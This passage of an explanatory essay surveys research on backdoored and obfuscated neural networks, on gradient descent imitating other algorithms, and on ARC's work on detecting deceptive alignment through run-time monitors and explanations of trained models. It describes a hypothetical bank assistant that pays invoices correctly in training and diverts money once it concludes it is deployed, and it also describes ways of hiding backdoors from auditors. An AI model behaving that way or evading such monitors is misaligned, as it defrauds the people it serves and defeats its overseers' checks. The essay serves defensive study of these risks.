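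The training data were also unusually informative because they included documents describing the reward-model errors in plain language. Someone who reads enough of them can guess what the model learned, whereas a poisoned loan record contains no description of its purpose. The model also had no secret trigger. Its objective influenced its ordinary answers, so the investigators had a chance of seeing its effects without a key.

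*AuditBench* (2026) provides further models with hidden behaviours for testing audit techniques. To help conceal these behaviours, it prompts a language model to rewrite any answer that hints at them, changing the subject if necessary, until the answer reads like an unmodified assistant's. An auditor who received only the rewritten answers as training data would find no mention of the hidden behaviour. If she also had the prompt and the original answers, she could see what the behaviour was and that somebody had tried to hide it.

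## Gradient descent arranged to imitate other algorithms

Suppose Snoogle delivers a model and proves that it came from stochastic gradient descent on clean data. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example or small batch, instead of averaging over all the data first. Whether the bank can conclude that the model learned its behaviour and isn't an obfuscated program depends on the network and its starting weights.

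### Learning a parity

A parity function has a secret set of positions in a string of n bits. Its value is 1 if the number of 1s in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The learner sees random strings with their values and has to predict the values of new strings.

Elimination solves this easily. With three bits and secret positions 1 and 3, the strings 011 and 100 both have the value 1. If we add them bit by bit and count 1 + 1 as 0, we get 111, so the value of 111 must be 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to write every n-bit string as a sum of strings already seen.

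Parities can be much harder for ordinary neural networks to learn. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid. Each square was black or white at random, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network learned the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

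### Statistical queries

In 1998, Michael Kearns published a model of learning in which the learner uses statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. For each query, the learner submits a function Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent with very large batches works in much the same way, because each entry of the gradient is an average over the data and rounding adds an error.

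We can learn almost nothing about a secret parity from averages over labeled examples. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, we can split any query into Φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) does not depend on the secret set, so only the average of y·b(x) matters, which is the correlation between b and the secret parity. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of b's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most 1, which means that at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ.

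With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query can give the learner information about at most a million of the 10³⁰ possible sets. For all the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer, so the learner would need about 10²⁴ queries to search through every set.

Abbe and Sandon prove a similar limit for gradient descent itself. They consider a network of polynomial size, with any starting weights, trained on the average gradient over all inputs plus a little normally distributed noise. For large enough n, the network cannot learn a random parity with accuracy ½ + 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. This holds even when the noise variance is as small as 2^(−n/10), provided the learning rate and the gradient's entries do not exceed 2^(n/10).

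### A network that runs another program

If gradient descent uses one example at a time, each gradient carries that example's details, and the limit no longer applies. Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent can then match any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples. For each such algorithm, there is a polynomial-size network, with starting weights computable in polynomial time, that reaches the same accuracy after polynomially many steps, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. The starting weights may depend on the kind of problem, but not on the particular function being learned. Each example also comes with two extra random bits.

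The network contains a Boolean circuit that carries out the other algorithm's steps. Training must not change this circuit, so Abbe and Sandon use units that output 2 for any input above 1.5 and −2 for any input below −1.5. These outputs stand for 1 and 0. An AND unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2, −2 or −6, so small changes to its weights don't change its output. The gradient is therefore zero, as it was for the signature check that survived further training.

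The network also needs a memory that training does change. Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight, and the circuit can open or block the paths from that weight to the network's output. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that if a path is open and the network gives the wrong answer, the update subtracts exactly twice the weight's value from the weight, which reverses its sign.

When the network gives the right answer, however, the gradient is zero and the memory can't change. During the learning phase, the circuit therefore takes one of the random bits as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the update stores the example with the guess. Otherwise, nothing changes. The network stores only about half of the examples, but every label it stores is correct.

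For parities, the memory has room for n examples and a counter. The circuit checks whether each new string is a sum of stored strings. If it is, the network outputs the sum of those strings' labels. Otherwise, it tries to store the new string. After about 2n examples, it can answer for every string. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), the conference version of the paper, a network of size O(n²) and depth O(log n) is enough.

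Those expressions leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. In the general construction, the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, whatever the problem. Abbe and Sandon note that a different activation function would reduce this minimum to about 1,000. They also give a version that tolerates small errors in every weight at every step and writes to each memory location only once.

### Batch size and precision

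In practice, developers average gradients over batches and store them with limited precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when this prevents gradient descent from imitating other algorithms. Let b be the number of examples in a batch, and suppose the computer limits each gradient entry to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ.

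If bρ < 1/8, stochastic gradient descent can still match any algorithm that learns from examples. For polynomial-time algorithms, a polynomial-size neural network is enough if ρ is also below 1/12 and the network uses a special activation function.

Suppose bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p is the number of weights, and δ is a small allowance for extra error. Then gradient descent can do no more than an algorithm that makes Tp statistical queries with an error of ρ/8, so it can't learn parities in polynomial time.

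With ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, the first result covers batches of up to 127 examples. The second applies only to batches larger than about a million times the constant and the logarithm. The two theorems do not establish exactly what gradient descent can do with batch sizes in between.

The first condition arises because a single example can change a batch average by 1/b. If the rounding is finer than that, the network can count exactly how many examples in a batch have a given property. It counts how many begin with 0 and how many with 1, then picks one group with probability proportional to its size. In the next batch, it does the same for the second bit among the examples that begin with the chosen bit. It continues until exactly one example in a batch fits, and then further counts give the rest of that example's bits. Once the network has collected enough random examples this way, it can use elimination.

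### An obfuscator as the last step of training

Obfuscators also run in polynomial time, so Snoogle could make stochastic gradient descent imitate a learning algorithm that ends with an obfuscation step. After finding a good classifier, the algorithm would obfuscate it, using the random bits that come with the examples, and overwrite its intermediate results with the obfuscated program. The finished network would answer by running this program, which stochastic gradient descent would have written into its memory. Snoogle could also have the algorithm add a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

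Abbe and Sandon's theorem guarantees accuracy but does not describe the finished weights, and they do not discuss obfuscation. Their noise-tolerant version would need changes to work for this purpose, because it never overwrites anything and instead keeps the training examples in memory and computes each answer from them. But the first version shows that training by gradient descent does not by itself rule out an obfuscated result.

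Large batches and coarse rounding don't rule out a backdoor either. A statistical query algorithm has limited access to the data, but it can perform any computation on the answers to its queries, including obfuscation. Snoogle could even put an obfuscated program in the part of the network that never changes and let training adjust something harmless.

If the bank has the complete training record, it may be able to read the classifier from intermediate weights saved before the algorithm overwrites it. Snoogle could try to prevent this by also obfuscating the circuit in the starting network and having it encrypt its intermediate results. The bank would then need to know how the starting network was made.

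### Standard starting weights

This requires a very strange starting network. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses their activation function in practice, the learning rate is deliberately set so high that updates overshoot, and running the other algorithm directly would take much less computation. They list ideas for a version with more ordinary settings but do not prove that it works. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the result was relevant to the networks people use.

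The bank would notice such a network if the training record included the starting weights, because they would encode a circuit. Developers normally draw starting weights independently at random, which would almost never produce such a circuit. Even if only the signs of 1,000 weights had to be right, the chance would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. The bank should still control the source of the random numbers, since the cosine network's weights also looked random.

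With standard starting weights, gradient descent can't imitate every algorithm. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, show this for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer before it. Their example function is the remainder when the sum of d numbers, each +1 or −1, is divided by 8. If the starting weights are normally distributed and the training labels contain some random noise, stochastic gradient descent cannot learn this function in polynomial time. The proof assumes that Learning Parities with Noise is hard, meaning that it is hard to learn a parity when some of the labels are wrong and simple elimination therefore fails.

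The proof uses a symmetry of the starting weights. A normally distributed weight is as likely to be 0.7 as −0.7, so training works equally well if somebody secretly reverses the signs of some input coordinates throughout the data. A network that could learn the original sum could therefore learn it after any secret pattern of reversals, but this would solve the noisy parity problem. This obstacle doesn't apply to a network with hand-picked starting weights, because its designer can build the function in.

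### The argument from simplicity

Other theorems describe what gradient descent finds easy. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider fully connected networks with symmetric random starting weights, trained on strings of +1s and −1s by gradient descent with a little noise. Such networks can learn to do noticeably better than a constant prediction of zero only if the function correlates with a parity of very few coordinates or of nearly all of them. (The grid of black squares belongs to the second case, so some random starting weights should allow a network to make progress on it.)

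How quickly training learns a function of only a few coordinates also depends on whether it can find them one by one. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is relatively easy to learn, because each term adds one coordinate to those already found. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone takes longer, because knowing just one or two of the coordinates doesn't help predict it.

Abbe and Sandon expect natural data to be more like the easy case. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network probably already computes something related to the colour of that pixel, so training can build on that.

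This suggests an argument that ordinary training would not produce an obfuscated program. Training improves a network through small changes, each of which makes the answers slightly better. An obfuscated program is usually no better than noise until it is complete, so no sequence of small improvements would lead to it, and training from ordinary random weights should not reach it.

The argument is plausible but far from proven. The theorems are about functions, and obfuscation changes only how a program computes a function. For example, "Approve if the income is above 30,000" is a very simple rule, and its obfuscated form gives exactly the same answers. So even though training is biased toward simple functions, the bank may be unable to read the weights that compute them.

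A function can have a short program without being "simple" in the sense used here. For example, a parity has a very short program, but gradient descent often fails to learn it. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) gives further examples for networks with built-in symmetries, namely polynomials with few terms that gradient descent can't learn efficiently but another algorithm can. So these results do not show that training prefers short or readable programs. If they did, they would be much stronger evidence against obfuscation, because obfuscated programs are long.

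Some of the negative results also cover only the worst case. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the full data cannot learn, in polynomially many steps, every function that a ReLU network of width O(n) can compute. Most such functions could still be easy to learn, and the theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent.

A preference for simple functions also does not affect hard problems that come from an untrained part of the network, such as the frozen first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks.

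## Treating ordinary training as the attacker

Someone planted each of the backdoors discussed so far. Even when gradient descent made a network imitate another program, someone had to choose the network's unusual starting weights. Suppose the bank trains an assistant to pay invoices and move money between accounts. It uses clean data, honest randomness and standard starting weights, and nobody tampers with anything. The bank could still end up with an assistant that pays invoices correctly whenever it appears to be in training, and diverts money when it doesn't.

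Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A deceptively aligned model works out what its training rewards and performs well by that standard unless it sees clues that training is over.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes how this could happen by accident. Gradient descent might give a capable system an ambitious long-term goal that nobody intended. If wide deployment would serve that goal, the system would have a reason to look good in every evaluation. Training would then reward the unintended goal, and further training might make the system more capable without correcting the goal. Christiano considers this quite possible, but not certain.

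### Matching the parts

Christiano and his co-authors designed their run-time game partly as a model of this problem. Its parts correspond as follows:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | The training distribution |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates on every input |
| Backdoored function f\* | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x\* | A "defection trigger", an input with clues that training is over |
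| Attacker | The training process |
| Run-time defender | A monitor that checks inputs while the model is in use |

The two models behave alike on ordinary training inputs and differently on defection triggers, just as f and f\* do. Run-time detection is reasonable to study here because a developer can monitor a model after deploying it.

The analogy also limits how often the two models can disagree, because ARC argues that training would remove deceptive behaviour that appeared often. The largest models of Souly and colleagues have 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens of text. If each token counts as one input, a deceptive model with a disagreement rate of ε = 10⁻⁹ would misbehave about 260 times in training, and training could correct it each time. With ε = 10⁻¹³, it would probably never misbehave. If the VC dimension d is also about 13 billion, the bound 1 − 15dε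 then gives a defender with unlimited time a confidence of at least 98%. Such a defender should therefore be able to catch, in the game, a model that defects rarely enough to survive training.

### Four conclusions

ARC draws four conclusions from its own results and the earlier work on undetectable backdoors:

1. It is computationally infeasible, under worst-case assumptions, to decide from the finished model alone whether it is deceptively aligned.
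2. It may be possible in practice to detect defection triggers at run time, or to make the model stop being deceptive, by regularisation. This means replacing the model with a similar but less peculiar one, as relearning and voting does. Success depends on the method of regularisation.
3. It is computationally infeasible, under worst-case assumptions, to detect defection triggers at run time.
4. Run-time detection "can perhaps be made computationally feasible, even under worst-case assumptions", with information about how the model came out of its training.

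The claims of infeasibility are supported by proofs, given the usual cryptographic assumptions. But the proofs show only that some models resist detection, and ordinary training may never produce such a model. The "perhaps" has much weaker formal support, a single example in which the defender catches the trigger in an obfuscated circuit because she has the key K. Christiano and colleagues are just as cautious, writing that access to the whole training process "may be enough" to detect the trigger despite obfuscation.

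### A trigger that chance did not pick

An unconstrained attacker always wins the game, and ARC acknowledges that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. ARC requires the trigger to be chosen at random, but nothing in training corresponds to this. A deceptively aligned assistant would instead defect on inputs it singles out by its own reasoning, such as an invoice that mentions events from after training ended.

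This undermines relearning and voting, because the guarantee covers only triggers drawn at random from the training distribution D, and an invoice full of later news is not drawn that way.

ARC's second objection is that training a new model from scratch may reproduce the fault. If ordinary training led to a deceptive model once, training on that model's answers might do so again. The new models would then give the same answer as the suspect model on the trigger, and its answer would pass the vote. Other kinds of regularisation could fail similarly, because many favour deep, general strategies, and reasoning about how to achieve a goal is one of these even when the goal is not the intended one.

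Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model arrives at a particular answer, like the depth test for decision trees. A deceptive model has to conclude that training is over before it misbehaves, and a defence that detected this step would work regardless of how the trigger arose. But the model might check for signs of training on every input, so the defence would have to detect the rare cases where the model concludes that training is over, not just the check itself. Few defences of this kind exist, even for simple classes of functions.

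Ordinary training is also a weaker attacker in some respects, because nobody designs gradient descent to defeat a particular detector, whereas the attacker in the game knows the defender's method. ARC therefore suggests studying attackers with limited computing power. It also suggests letting the attacker choose the trigger, provided that the trigger meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. That setup would more closely resemble a model that waits for convincing evidence before it defects.

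### No key in an ordinary training record

Someone who plants a backdoor has to know something that the defender doesn't, and a record of the planting may contain it. This may be a reason not to expect too much from ordinary training records, but it is an inference from the constructions, not a published result.

In the cryptographic cases, the right record helps because it contains a short secret, such as the key K to the obfuscated circuit or the cosine network's vector s. Somebody chose each secret before building the model, so it exists in one place and in a form a short program can use.

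The record of an ordinary training run need not contain a trigger, because nobody chose one. It also contains no copy of the original function f, which in this analogy is a cooperative model that training could have produced but didn't. The nearest substitute would be an earlier version of the model, saved before the deception began. But that version would also be less capable, so it would disagree with the finished model on many harmless inputs, and a monitor that compared the two would constantly raise false alarms. If the deception developed gradually, there might be no clean version to save.

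The random seed is short, and together with the code and data it determines all the weights if the computers repeat the arithmetic exactly. But the only obvious way to use it is to repeat the training, which would give the bank a second copy of the same model.

The rest of the record is enormous. If the 13-billion-parameter model processes a million tokens per step, its training takes 260,000 steps. Saving every weight after each step, at two bytes per weight, would take nearly seven petabytes. The saved weights would include every intermediate stage of whatever made the model deceptive, but nobody knows which ones to examine, and there may be too many to interpret.

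Even a perfect training record would not reveal answers that nobody ever knew, such as the colliding inputs in an honest network of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues studied.

The argument doesn't prove that ordinary records are useless. A long record could still help if some algorithm could process all of it, even though no single part of it gave the answer.

### Informal obfuscation

ARC thinks it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could hide a behaviour in a looser sense, because people who study trained networks still can't understand most of their workings. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example that he can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems from a simple distribution, but can't predict that rate by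 analysing the model's arithmetic.

This is good evidence about current tools but weaker evidence about what is possible. Formal obfuscation defeats every fast method if its assumptions hold, whereas a better method may work on a network that is merely confusing.

Some expect the training history to be useful because gradient descent builds a model in many small steps. An algorithm that followed training might need to explain only a small change at each step, rather than the whole finished network at once. Like the argument that training favours simple functions, this is plausible but unproven. A small change to the weights may change what the model computes in a way that has no short description.

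### Searching for an explanation during training

In 2022, Christiano argued that one algorithm could search for an explanation of a model while another trained the model. If the explanation takes no more parameters to write down than the model does, a blind search for the explanation should take no longer than a blind search for the model. If training instead improves the model by small random changes, each change must require only a similarly small change to the explanation for the argument to hold. Christiano thought it plausible that gradient descent would work the same way.

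He also saw that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a correlation between two distant cells might require describing a moving pattern that covers 250 cells. But the pattern can only cause a noticeable correlation if it often forms by chance, so an algorithm that simulates random grids for as long as the model does should come across it.

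The explanation need not make sense to a human, because an algorithm will use it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the explanation as mathematical rather than written in natural language, and hopes to use it to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC allows the explanation to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible.

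That algorithm, the estimator, has to predict the model's average output by deduction from the model's structure. Suppose an alarm sounds only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

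An estimator that merely generalised from examples would not qualify. Suppose the model's structure gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs tested. The estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the structure suggests that other inputs behave the same way. An estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the model always outputs 1.

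Write M for the model, π for the explanation and G for the estimator. If G may take about as long as k runs of M, ARC asks that

(G(M, π) − E[M(x)])² ≤ Var[M(x)] / k.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging k random runs. The full version averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the model, so that π can't simply contain the answer. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in every case to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure. "Deduction" still has no formal definition.

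In the version ARC calls "train and explain", a training algorithm T turns a random seed into a model, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E may take at most a constant factor longer than T, and it can reproduce every step T takes. If T were Snoogle's procedure for the obfuscated circuit, the seed would determine K, and E could copy K into the explanation. The cryptographic constructions therefore don't obviously refute ARC's conjecture that a suitable E exists for every T. However, the conjecture doesn't include a method for finding E.

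ARC also gives a case in which E needs access to the training. Suppose T tries many random sets of parameters and keeps the one with the highest average output. With a million attempts and normally distributed averages, the highest is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean. The selected parameters reached this average by chance, so nothing in their structure explains it. With access to the search, E can record that the parameters are unusual, but G has no quick way to check this and must rely on E's record.

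### Can there be facts with no explanation?

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. The underlying idea is that if something very surprising is true of a mathematical object, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits is exceptional if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random circuit would have about 2ⁿ violations on average. The chance of none is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that a single fast algorithm can verify a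 polynomial-length explanation for each exceptional circuit, but would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

Obfuscation is not an obvious counterexample, because an explanation could include the original circuit and the random bits the obfuscator used. Anyone who had not seen how the circuit was constructed would still find it hard to discover that explanation.

David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, gives a more awkward case from pure mathematics, the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Matolcsi reports that mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but that he and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

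Suitable 16-by-16 grids exist, even though a naive count suggests that they should not. In a random grid of this size, two given rows agree in exactly half of their positions with probability 0.196. There are 120 pairs of rows and 2²⁵⁶ grids, so if the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable grids would be about one in 58 million. One can build a suitable grid by arranging four copies of a suitable 8-by-8 grid in a square and reversing the signs in one copy. Repeating this doubling explains the powers of two, and other constructions cover many more sizes, but the conjecture is about all multiples of four. ARC's principle implies that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found, which Matolcsi calls an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. The conjecture is not a decisive counterexample to the principle, because somebody may yet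 find the explanation.

Even with an explanation, a defender would have to distinguish good behaviour with a good cause from good behaviour with a bad one. Christiano's closest attempt at a counterexample, also from 2022, uses prime numbers. If n is prime, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by n, for every whole number a. A few composite numbers also pass this test, but for a different reason. For example, 561 = 3 · 11 · 17 passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its three factors, all divide 560. Mathematicians later found fast tests that separate such numbers from primes, so the counterexample failed. But the original test doesn't show how to construct the better ones, and an algorithm that had learned only the original might be unable to find them.

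### Matolcsi's doubts and ARC's reply

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. His greatest worry is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because its training text does, for historical reasons. Researchers explaining the model must take such facts as given. But if they can also assume that the model always behaves nicely when asked to, they will miss deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be assumed and which need explaining.

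He also doubted that the search would focus on the right things. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't connect the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached anything related to deception.

A 2026 reply in the discussion of his post, by a researcher newly back at ARC (evidently Christiano), changes the plan. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, if a model plays chess against a known program, the estimator should be able to predict how much losing the queen reduces the model's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. The explanation should be about as long as the model and describe all the structure the model has learned, instead of concentrating on selected questions as before.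 The estimator would work out unimportant details as needed.

Facts about the outside world would come from a separate search designed to find simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not accept it as a basic fact. This is a reasonable answer to Matolcsi's first worry, but it is still a plan, and according to the reply, this part is not currently ARC's main focus.

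The explaining algorithm has to be present from the start of training, but companies often continue training a model they made earlier. Matolcsi believes that if no one had built an explanation during the earlier training, ARC's plan might fail unless the company retrained the model from scratch.

### Results so far

ARC's published successes concern random objects. In 2025 it reported deductive methods that match sampling for several problems, such as estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this to wide networks of the simplest kind, in which each layer feeds only into the next. Its theory and experiments both show a substantial advantage over sampling. The result applies to networks before any training, so there is no training history to explain and π can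 be empty. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) also studies randomly initialised networks.

By 2025, ARC had come closest to using a training record in its work on a network with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer. The explaining algorithm would take the full transcript of stochastic gradient descent as input and produce summary numbers about the function the network computes. ARC believed it could learn these numbers alongside the training, but had not finished the method for turning them into an estimate. The cosine network has the same arrangement of layers, but ARC's guarantee would be an average over honestly drawn first layers, so it would not by itself protect a bank that let Snoogle draw the first layer.

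In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations exist for what trained networks do, but more likely than not that explaining a behaviour is much harder than finding it by training. The history of mathematics gives him some hope, since people have usually managed to explain the phenomena they found. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers at about 10%, while Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at approximately zero. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
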